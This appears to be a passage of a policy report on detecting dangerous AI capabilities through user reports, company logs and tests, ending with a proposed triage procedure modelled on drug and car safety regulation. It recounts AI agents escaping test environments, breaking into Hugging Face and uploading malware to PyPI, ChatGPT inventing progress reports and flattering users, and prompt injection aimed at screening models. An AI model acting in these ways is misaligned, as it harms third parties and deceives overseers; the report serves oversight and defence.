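Reporting takes up companies' and users' time. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents across 22 agencies, some of which duplicate one another. California has tried to limit this problem in SB 53, whose incident-reporting section (reproduced by the legal site CounselStack) allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Users have less help, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher warning a dozen organisations about the same flaw could need a day or more just to fill in the forms.

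Confidentiality is harder to settle, because the details that make a report useful can also create legal risk for the company. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing the company. Companies may respond by writing less down. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians were more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

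A report about a hacking capability may contain a working attack. If the same prompts would produce other attacks, the recipient may have to keep it secret even after the software's makers have fixed the flaw. That is a good reason to withhold the exploit code and prompts, but a weaker reason to withhold the model's name, the date and the general kind of ability, which other developers could use to check their own models. SB 53's yearly summary combines and anonymises the reports, so it may omit even these details.

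A serious objection to collecting reports of near misses and hazards is that they could overload the agency that receives them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare occur up to 300 times as often as harm. At that upper rate, an agency that received ten harm reports a month would also receive 3,000 near-miss reports if people reported every one. If each report took an hour to check, the agency would need nearly 20 full-time staff to check them.

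People report far fewer than that, though. In one hospital study, about 82% of the reported incidents had caused no harm, or four to five for every harmful one. At that ratio, ten harm reports a month would come with fewer than 50 others, and a small team could read them all. AI could still generate more reports, since it has far more users than hospitals have staff, and false reports like those that swamped curl would add to the load.

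Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a system that accepts reports of any problem. They suggest that hazards only experts can discover may need a separate channel. This channel could ask up front for a reproducer and a session log, which most people with ordinary complaints would not have. The administrator has both, so her report would not have to wait behind complaints about slow replies and cancelled subscriptions.

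## User reports compared with companies' own logs and tests

AI developers can look for problems without waiting for user reports, because they keep logs of how people use the models they host and can run new tests at any time. In a few well-documented cases, users and the company, through its own logs or tests, both had a chance to notice the same problem.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Many users complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they suggested (VentureBeat, 2025), and such complaints led OpenAI to reverse its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests before the launch had given little sign of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company measured their reactions. Some expert testers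 felt that the model was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company trusted the test figures and released the update.

The figures were misleading because the A/B test mainly measured whether people liked the answers. Someone who hears that his business plan is brilliant will probably click thumbs-up. The flaw is easier to see for a friend who reads the conversation later, or for a user who notices that the model calls all his plans brilliant. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the update, and it thinks this probably made the model more flattering. Written complaints were more useful than clicks because they described what the model had done.

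OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw it on Monday. The company was watching both usage data and user feedback, so the episode doesn't show how long it would have taken to notice the problem with only one of them.

### Faults that Claude's tests missed

Anthropic took much longer to diagnose a decline in Claude. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It found three faults. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made Claude discard the most likely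 next word.

Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline. The server fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, it would affect about four questions in a 500-question test, and getting all four wrong would lower the score by less than one percentage point. Chance alone typically shifts a score of 80% on such a test by nearly two points. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, and Anthropic was not yet running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served the public.

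Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. A few people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, so user reports seemed to contradict each other. On 29 August a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, and the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

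Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notes, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the faults. After engineers found the word-choice fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, they noticed matching complaints about Claude Opus 3, which gave them another model to check.

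Much the same thing happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. Neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of the product had at first reproduced the problems. The first change made Claude think less by default. A programming error in the second made it repeatedly forget its earlier reasoning, and the third limited the length of its answers. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the forgetting in most of their sessions.

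| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude inserts foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Opus 3 discards likely words | 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17 |
| Claude Code thinks less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
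| Claude Code forgets its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code limits its answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Faults with an obvious symptom, such as Thai words in an English answer, lasted days, while most of those with vaguer symptoms lasted weeks. The length limit was an exception because Anthropic was already investigating when it introduced the limit, and a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop in performance.

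Anthropic's tests had shown that the change to Claude's default thinking would make Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster, so the change was not really a failure of testing. The company thought users would accept the trade. Their complaints showed that many did not, which no test of ability could have revealed.

Users were better at noticing a decline in Claude than at explaining it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, and linked this to shallower thinking. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's full reasoning. Others suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power.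 Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, although it had reduced the default effort partly to save tokens.

In all these episodes the model became worse or more annoying to use, so users had a reason to complain. They would have no such reason if a model became better at breaking into servers. The episodes are therefore good evidence that user reports can reveal changes in everyday behaviour, but little evidence that they can reveal hacking ability.

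### What logs add

Companies can use their logs to calculate what share of users a problem affected, which they can't do from user reports alone. Anthropic, for example, worked out that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Logs also contain whole conversations, so a checker can see what the user asked for and how much the user helped the model.

For detecting hacking ability, the main advantage of company logs over user reports is that logs include people who never post about what they did. In the invented example of 1,000 attempts to break into a well-defended server, 50 succeeded and an analyst could expect one report. If all the attempts used a model hosted by its developer, the developer would have records of all 1,000, but it would still have to recognise the 50 successes among millions of ordinary conversations.

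Logs are especially valuable when the user has something to hide. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spying that the company's threat intelligence team identified and stopped. The spies would not have described their methods on a forum. A victim might have noticed the intrusion, but would have had trouble telling whether a model was behind it, and which one. Anthropic also needed its records to link the ransomware seller to Claude.

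Companies' misuse reports are also biased. A company can describe only the campaigns it caught, so its reports cannot show what share it missed. It also has an interest in looking vigilant.

### Using AI to find unknown problems

A company that searches its logs usually has to know what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to get around this. OpenAI used reasoning models to read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, and find ones where the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar problems together.

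Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. That makes the search more efficient, but mood is a weak clue. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 20 in every 1,000 conversations with a worsening mood would contain one, and the other 980 would be false leads. Finding violations therefore depends mostly on the AI judges.

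The judges found a wide range of problems. In one conversation, ChatGPT insisted that there had been no recent earthquake near a user who had just felt one. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports for hours. The judges also rediscovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for, which suggests that they were detecting real patterns.

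When OpenAI compared the judges' ratings with those of human experts, GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. The test set contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of the judges' alarms would probably be false in everyday use. The method should keep improving as models get stronger.

A search that starts with unhappy users will miss most people who have just received a working exploit. It might even miss flattery like GPT-4o's, at least until the user acts on bad advice and comes back upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judges examined the conversation only because the pleas for money looked like signs of the user's own distress, and Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch".

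To look for hacking ability, a developer could instead have AI judges search for conversations in which code ran successfully against a difficult target, whatever the user's mood. This would find successes that nobody complained about, but also many conversations with students doing exercises and professionals testing their own systems.

### What logs leave out

A company's logs often don't show what happened after the user acted on a response. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program) to delete selected data. The macro removed entire rows, and OpenAI's judges could identify the mistake only because the user returned to say that all his data was gone. If he had closed the window and restored a backup, the log would have appeared to record a successful request. Similarly, a log may contain an exploit but not show whether it worked on a machine the company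 cannot see.

When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer may have no log of what they do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a legitimate case. The company tried to analyse an attack on its systems using commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on its own computers, and none of the attacker's data left those computers. A criminal could keep their use of a model private in the same way.

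Each company also sees only its own part of an event. An agent may use one developer's model, a cloud provider's computers and a password stolen from a third company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Who discovered the agent incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, companies and outside investigators revealed a series of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits. They came to light in several ways:

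- Hugging Face's own AI-assisted security monitoring detected the intrusion by OpenAI's test models, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible.
- OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
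- Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three break-ins by its models, which it described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- The UK's AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.
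- Outside researchers found thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.
- OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, the earliest from October 2025, as reported by Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*.
- Anthropic itself discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and in October it disclosed the visa applications.

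None of these accounts mentions an ordinary user who reported the problem first. GovAI's list of how the public learned of recent incidents doesn't include users either. It includes independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

Most of the incidents happened in training or tests, where no ordinary users were present to notice them, so they do not show how well users would detect a similar break-in by a released model.

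Anthropic could initially contact only two of the three organisations affected in its first set of break-ins, and neither had detected the activity. In one of these incidents, Claude uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it.

The companies had logs but were slow to understand them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes several missed warnings. Its monitoring raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and staff decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they shut down a compromised server, but hacking tests resumed two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

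On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A new internal alert arrived on 19 July. The next day, the two companies found that they were investigating some of the same stolen credentials, which led OpenAI to trace the activity to its own models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two teams connected. Neither company could explain the whole event from its own records alone.

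Anthropic's search also missed a break-in from January because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts. It found this fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The scan and review are much better evidence that there were no other such cases than a lack of complaints would be, but they came about seven months after the first break-in.

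The German wiki is the closest of these cases to an organic user report, because anyone could read what the agents had written there. But the people who found the posts were looking for them. After the first report, a volunteer had his own AI agent search for the odd names and phrases that the agents on the wiki had reused. Volunteers have since linked at least 14 websites to probable agent activity, including one for a high school chemistry class. They have not traced most of the new sites to any company, and much of what they found lacks independent confirmation.

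OpenAI has since made it easier for its own staff to report problems. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, which could help with incidents inside the company, where employees see things that customers cannot. The company plans to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, such as those involving other companies, will take longer.

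### Which route suits which capability

| What an investigator wants to detect | Most useful evidence | What user reports can add |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or unpleasant behaviour towards users | User reports, then logs to measure how common it is | Often the first warning |
| Skill at finding software flaws | Controlled tests and confirmed bug reports | Proof that outsiders can get similar results |
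| Ability to break into defended networks | Tests with large budgets, then searches of logs | An occasional success that testers missed |
| Criminal use of a hosted model | The developer's logs | Very little, because the user wants secrecy |
| Agents attacking other organisations | Victims' security monitoring combined with developers' logs | Perhaps the first sign of damage |
| Uses of open-weight models on private hardware | Independent tests and public posts | Sometimes the only account of what a user achieved |

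Tests are the best starting point for measuring a model's hacking ability, and developers can then check logs to see whether real users have got further than the testers did. A good user report makes both easier because it identifies a conversation to examine or includes a task for testers to repeat. When a user reports a conversation, engineers can also gain permission to read it where privacy rules would otherwise prevent them.

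A user report may be the only evidence when an important event happens on systems that developers and testers can't see. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but nobody else can easily test the version that one user has retrained, connected to her own tools and run for a week on her own computers. If that version breaks into a well-defended test server there, others may learn of it only if she reports it or if someone later uses a similar system in an attack that the victim notices.

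## How a lab or regulator could triage reports

A report like hers helps only if the person who opens it recognises what it might mean and has time to check it. Triage means sorting reports by urgency and credibility so that limited staff check the most urgent and credible ones first. Drug regulators, software maintainers and car safety regulators all do this, and AI developers could copy many of their methods. They could also learn from the mistake of the US car safety regulator, which overlooked a deadly fault that drivers had been describing to it for years.

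### How a car safety regulator missed a deadly fault

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from drivers and can order manufacturers to recall dangerous cars. In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began a recall that grew to 8.7 million cars. The ignition switch could slip out of the "on" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and disabled the air bags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

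NHTSA had been receiving reports about the switch since 2003. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examines what happened to those reports. Some were excellent. In June 2005 a driver sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, saying that her Chevrolet Cobalt had turned itself off three times while she was driving. A service manager had made the switch turn by hitting her keychain with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. NHTSA therefore had something close to a method for reproducing the fault almost nine years before the recall.

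In 2014 a single NHTSA employee did the first screening of all complaints, about 330 a day. He spent roughly half his time on other work, which left less than a minute for each complaint. He passed about 10% to eight specialists, and the auditors found no assurance that anyone looked at the rest again. NHTSA began to require written notes on complaints in 2013. From then until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected cars, of which he passed on 27. Eleven of those mentioned front air bags that had not opened, and the specialists dropped all eleven.

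The staff also lacked the knowledge to interpret what they read, so hiring more people would not have solved the whole problem. Three of the specialists who handled air bag complaints had no training in air bags. In 2007 two employees reviewed the file on a fatal crash. It included a state trooper's report that connected the switch to the air bags, but neither employee noted the connection. Later that year a panel turned down a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and a similar car, wrongly blaming the failures on unworn seat belts and on the cars leaving the road. An air bag investigator also argued that drivers complained about these cars no more often than about comparable ones, but complaint rates could not show that the air bags in these cars were failing for a distinct reason.

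The panel did not record why it refused. It wanted someone to keep watching the issue, but the employee with that job left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and staff noticed only after the recall.

NHTSA has since reorganised its defects office and written good rules, but its staff often did not follow them. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that in 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints and found that 32,482 (43%) needed further review. The inspector general's follow-up audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that 41% of the office's records had no priority score, including some about fires and fuel leaks. Of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed their time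 targets. Preliminary investigations were supposed to take 120 days and had been open for 617 on average.

### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below is a proposed way to triage reports about dangerous AI capabilities. Most of the steps come from working systems in other fields, and the last column shows which parts are new.

| Step | What staff do | Established practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
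| Intake | Record the model version, date, tools, transcript and reproducer | Established for software flaws, adapted to AI |
| Duplicates | Link reports of the same event and count independent ones separately | Established in drug safety |
| Authenticity | Check that a real user had this session with this model | Established in part; matching reports to a developer's logs as a routine step is a proposal |
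| Scoring | Rate severity, novelty and ease of checking | Severity and novelty are established; the scale below is a proposal |
| Replication | Run the exploit, then give the model the same task many times | Each part is established; combining them in triage is a proposal |
| Comparison | Give the task to older models and ordinary tools | Car regulators compare similar cars; the AI version is a proposal |
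| Escalation | Pass the report to someone who can restrict or change the model | Established; the triggers below are a proposal |
| Reply | Tell the reporter the result and reconsider if she has a good objection | Established at curl |

### Collecting the facts

Drug regulators require little information in an initial report. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets four minimum criteria: a suspected reaction or similar observation, a suspected drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. If one is missing, the company should try to get it. An equivalent minimum for AI would be a description of what the model did, the model's name, an approximate time, and someone who saw it happen. Staff could ask for other details later.

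Software maintainers ask for more detail because they cannot look up what the reporter saw. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires an exact version and rejects descriptions such as "latest mainline". It also requires readable source code that reproduces the bug, not just a compiled program. A lab should ask for these details too, along with the tools and permissions the model had, but it should not reject a report that lacks them if it can find the session in its own logs. An outside body has no such logs, so it needs stricter rules.

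Reporters should not have to classify what they saw. NHTSA's first screener estimated that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the car. Contractors also misfiled complaints. In 2003 a driver reported that his engine stopped whenever his knee hit the keys, and the contractors filed it partly under headlights. Under the European guideline, companies should keep the reporter's own words, which would let staff search for "keys" or "knee" later even if the category was wrong. For the same reason, an AI lab should keep the original post as well as any summary by a language model.

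Removing duplicates takes some judgment, because similar reports may only retell one event, or they may show that different people got the same result, which is strong evidence. Staff should link related reports instead of deleting them, and note who saw the event first-hand. Shaffer Shane and colleagues kept the highest-scoring post from each group, or the original first-person account where they could identify it. They acknowledge that their method may sometimes have merged different events. Staff can correct this mistake later if they have kept both reports.

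### Checking authenticity and setting priorities

The European guideline warns that a social media username does not prove that a real person is behind a report. A lab can do better by asking the reporter for permission to find her session and compare it with the transcript she sent. A match proves what the model wrote, but not what happened on her computer. A regulator could ask her for a link to the conversation, or for details that someone who had only read the story would not know.

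The kernel team may abandon reports if the people who sent them do not answer promptly or cannot discuss their findings. This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but a lab should make an exception for serious claims. Someone who has broken a company's terms of use may stop answering out of fear, even though her exploit still works.

Reports that staff cannot resolve need separate categories. WHO-UMC, the drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, rates causality from "certain" to "unlikely". It also labels cases "conditional" if they await more data and "unassessable" if nobody can judge or complete them. An AI lab could use these two labels to avoid recording unresolved reports as negative findings. WHO-UMC says such categories reduce disagreement between assessors but cannot eliminate uncertainty.

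The European guideline gives the highest priority to cases that are both serious and unexpected. If a company is unsure whether a reaction is expected, it should treat it as unexpected. NHTSA compares the severity of a fault with how often it occurs, and rates the fault as more severe if drivers would get no warning. One confirmed success is enough to show that an AI has a capability, so frequency matters much less here. The scale below therefore leaves it out and adds ease of checking.

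| Score | Severity | Novelty | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No plausible harm | Older models or ordinary tools do it easily | A description only |
| 1 | Damage to the user's own files | A known ability, but faster or cheaper | A screenshot |
| 2 | Control of an ordinary server | Better than the developer's tests showed | A full session log |
| 3 | Access to a well-defended system, or worse | Nothing comparable on record | A reproducer that strangers can run |

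Severity and novelty should decide how much effort a report deserves, and ease of checking should decide what to do first. A quick check should go ahead at once, even if the claim is improbable. A lab or regulator should not add the three scores together, because a trivial report with perfect evidence (1 + 1 + 3) would then tie with an extremely serious one that came with only a description (3 + 2 + 0).

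A claim that scores 3 for severity should also reach a senior person on the day it arrives, before anyone has confirmed it. NHTSA lets staff shorten the usual process when a risk is severe or changing quickly. A lab or regulator could reasonably escalate other claims when they come with a working exploit and score at least 2 for novelty.

### How many times to repeat the test

The kernel documentation says that a bug nobody can reproduce is by definition not a security bug. This rule works fairly well for ordinary software, which tends to do the same thing under the same conditions. It also works for exploit code that a model has written. But it does not work for judging whether the model can write such code, because the same model can fail at a request on one attempt and succeed on another.

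In drug safety, a rechallenge means giving a patient the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. WHO-UMC notes that this is rarely ethical. An AI lab has no such difficulty, as long as it uses an isolated machine, and it can repeat the test as often as it can afford. If the model succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, then over n runs:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

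If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success is 26% in ten runs (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and 95% in 100 runs (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A lab that closed every report of such a capability after ten failed runs would wrongly dismiss about three-quarters of them.

| True success rate | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
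| 3% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Even 100 failures do not show that the ability is absent. An analyst can estimate the highest success rate reasonably compatible with them by finding the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3%. For any large number of runs that all fail, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so 300 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 1%. An attacker with enough money can make 300 attempts too, so a low success rate may still be dangerous.

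These figures assume that every run starts in a fresh session with the same model version, tools and spending limit as the reporter's. If the reporter gave the model hints, staff should run the task with and without them to see how much they helped. Staff should exclude the reporter's own success when they estimate the rate, since she posted about it because it worked. After that, the lab can try better prompts and larger budgets to find out how much more the model can do.

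Staff should run older models as many times as the new one. Suppose the new model succeeds in three of 100 runs and an older one in none of 100. If the two were equally good, all three successes would still come from the new model about one time in eight. With nine successes in 300 runs against none in 300, that chance falls to about one in 500. Staff should also try ordinary tools, such as a fuzzer, because a flaw that a free scanner can find in ten minutes is little evidence of what the model can do. They should also ask a security expert how long the task would have taken her.

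### One report from post to decision

Suppose the system administrator from the earlier example, whose model broke into a copy of her firm's file server, writes to the developer on a Monday. The times and results below are invented, and the times exclude hours when only machines are working.

| Stage | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and search for duplicates | 10 minutes | A complete report that nobody else has sent |
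| Authenticity | 2 hours | Her transcript matches the developer's record |
| Scoring by two people | 30 minutes | Severity 2, novelty 2, ease of checking 3 |
| Running the exploit on a fresh server | 4 hours | It works, and no public catalogue lists the flaw |
| Repeated runs of the model | 8 hours | 9 successes in 300 |
| Comparison | 8 hours | An older model fails 300 times, and a fuzzer finds nothing in three days |
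| Decision by five people | 5 hours | The developer's earlier assessment was too low |
| Warning the software's maker and replying | 2 hours | The maker starts work on a fix |

The developer warns the maker of the server software on Tuesday, as soon as the exploit has worked. The maker needs to know about the flaw, and the fix is the same whether or not the model would find the flaw again.

The model fails in all of the first ten runs. A hurried team might have stopped there, but the model succeeds in three of the first 100. The older model fails in all 100 of its runs, but this is not yet convincing, so the team runs both models another 200 times over the weekend.

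The five people who meet the following Tuesday agree that the model can find and exploit new flaws in this kind of software. They do not conclude that it can break into a well-defended company, because nobody was monitoring or defending the copied server. They order a test on a defended network and a search of the logs for similar sessions. Until the results arrive, they limit this kind of work to customers whose identity the developer has verified. They write down their reasons, put one person in charge of the case, and set a date for the next review. NHTSA recorded no reasons in 2007, and it did not reassign the air bag issue when the employee watching it left.

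The whole case takes just under 30 hours of staff time, much less than finding it among the other reports. Suppose the lab receives 1,000 reports a week, of which 50 deserve an authenticity check and a score, five have an exploit to run and one goes through every stage. Opening each report and looking for duplicates takes ten minutes, or 167 hours in all. Authenticity checks and scoring take 125 hours, running the exploits takes 20, and the remaining stages take only 23. The total of 335 hours would keep eight or nine people busy full-time, and the first step accounts for half of it.

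A language model could do much of that first reading, but its mistakes would hide serious reports, just as the first screener's decisions hid complaints about the ignition switch. Reading a sample of the rejected reports is a weak check. If someone read a random 300 of the week's 950 rejected reports and found nothing serious, the pile could still plausibly contain seven serious ones. A better test would be to add old reports that experts have confirmed to the queue, with the names and dates changed, and count how many the model passes on. The lab or regulator should also instruct the model never to reject a claim merely because it sounds impossible, since a model would have dismissed the Jacobian counterexample for that reason.

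### What a lab can do and what a regulator can do

Only the lab can carry out some of these steps, because it has the logs, usually keeps older versions of the model, and can test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. It can also restrict the model within hours. A regulator would have to ask the lab for all of this.

A regulator can see reports about every company's models, and it does not lose sales when a report is true. NHTSA can demand technical information from a suspect car's manufacturer and from its competitors. An AI regulator with similar powers could send the administrator's task to every major developer and ask each to run it 300 times. If several models succeeded, restricting one of them would do little to protect anyone, and warning the makers of server software would be more urgent.

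The regulator also needs its own supply of reports. NHTSA relied on what its director of defects investigation called the "honor system" for much of the information that manufacturers had to submit. According to its staff, some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted this in 2014. The agency had the power to inspect manufacturers' records, but its officials said it had never done so. An AI developer could similarly use a vague label, such as "unexpected tool use" for a break-in.

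Rules about searching for reports can also give companies a reason not to look. Under the European drug guideline, companies do not have to search websites they do not control, but they must assess any suspected reaction they find there, so a company that never looks has less work. For AI, it would make more sense for a regulator or research institute to search public forums and send each developer the leads about its own models, since the posts cover models from many developers.

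Any legal reporting deadline should run from the day the lab has the basic facts, not from the end of its investigation. Otherwise a lab could postpone its report indefinitely by running more tests. The drug guideline gives companies 15 days to submit a serious and unexpected case, counted from the day any employee or contractor has enough information to meet the four minimum criteria. In the invented case, the developer would have had the basic facts on Monday, eight days before its decision.

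An AI developer's employees may know about a dangerous capability before any user does. US law forbids car companies to punish employees who give NHTSA information about a defect, and NHTSA can keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. A regulator that accepted user reports but didn't protect AI developers' staff in these ways would miss some of the best-informed witnesses.

### Too many reports, and false ones

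AI has made it easy to write a long, plausible report, and a public form could attract thousands. The procedure would fail if staff had to read every page. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed new kernel rules in April 2026 because unverified reports were wasting maintainers' time. Under the proposed rules, people who use AI should put a short summary first, leave out speculation about the consequences, and test their reproducer thoroughly. Reports that don't meet these requests may go unread.

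Such rules screen out careless reports, but they help little when most reports are correct, as they now are at curl. AI tools can produce working reproducers with "a prompt or two", as Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, so a reproducer no longer shows that a person put in much effort. A lab that receives mostly correct reports has to choose among them, which is why severity and novelty matter so much in the scoring.

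In October 2026 curl began to share this work with the public. Reporters now submit minor flaws openly on GitHub, where each starts with the label "vuln:ASSESS". Anyone can comment, and the maintainers then change the label to "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM". They will reconsider if someone objects convincingly. An AI developer could treat minor reports the same way, with an extra label for those it could not settle. Outsiders could then help find duplicates and repeat simple results. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share it.

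Some reports will be deliberate fakes. A competitor might send them to embarrass a developer, or a criminal might send hundreds to bury a real report. The reproducer itself might be an attack on whoever runs it. Refusing programs without source code, as the kernel team does, gives some protection against this, but a lab should also run every reproducer on an isolated machine. If a language model does the first screening, an attacker can hide instructions to it in the text of a report (prompt injection). The screening model should therefore be able to label reports but not to delete them, send messages or open other files.

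A skilled forger could submit a real exploit that he wrote himself and credit it to the model. The exploit would work when tested, so only the session log and repeated runs of the model could reveal the forgery. A report made with a hostile motive can still be true. If a competitor submits an exploit that works and the model produces it again, the developer has the same problem as if a customer had found it.

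### Privacy and dangerous details

A session log may contain passwords, customers' names or an employer's secrets. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames, display names and user IDs before they examined posts, and used only language models that do not keep their inputs for training. NHTSA removes personal details before publishing complaints. But a lab needs to know who sent a report to ask questions and recognise duplicates. It could keep contact details in a separate file that only a few employees can open, and give a log without names to the people who score and repeat the task.

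Publishing a report can also teach criminals how to repeat the attack. The curl project handles high and critical flaws privately and the rest in public. Stenberg accepts that this openness gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws, because those flaws are not terrible. Over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity. The kernel team treats any bug found with AI as already public, but asks reporters not to post the reproducer. Instead, it asks them to mention that they have one and send it privately on request.

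AI capabilities require more caution than either project needs, because the same prompts may produce other attacks after the server's maker fixes the flaw. A lab should keep new hacking reports private until it has scored them, and keep the prompts in serious ones private for longer than the exploit. It could still name the model version and the kind of target, which would give attackers a hint but probably not much help.

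### When the lab would prefer not to know

A developer that confirms a dangerous capability may have to restrict a profitable model, so it has a reason to find fault with the evidence. Most safeguards against this are routine records. In 2013, NHTSA's staff proposed 56 investigations of cars and other light vehicles. The agency did not open 32 of them, and it had no written justification for 18 of those decisions. According to Automotive Fleet, the inspector general later recommended that the agency record such justifications and set rules for when a third party should verify a manufacturer's information. An AI regulator could require the same, and have an outside laboratory repeat the tests for a random sample of the serious reports that a developer had rejected.

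A high success rate among escalated reports can also be a bad sign. NHTSA preferred to open investigations that would probably end in a recall, and about 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. One manager feared that the agency would lose credibility with manufacturers if it kept opening investigations that produced no result. But the inspector general found that this preference could leave serious problems uninvestigated. In 2013, for example, NHTSA declined to investigate headlamp failures despite about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow. If nearly every report that a lab escalates proves correct, the lab is probably being too strict and rejecting some true reports. A lab might also favour problems that it can solve with a new filter over those that would require it to withdraw the model.

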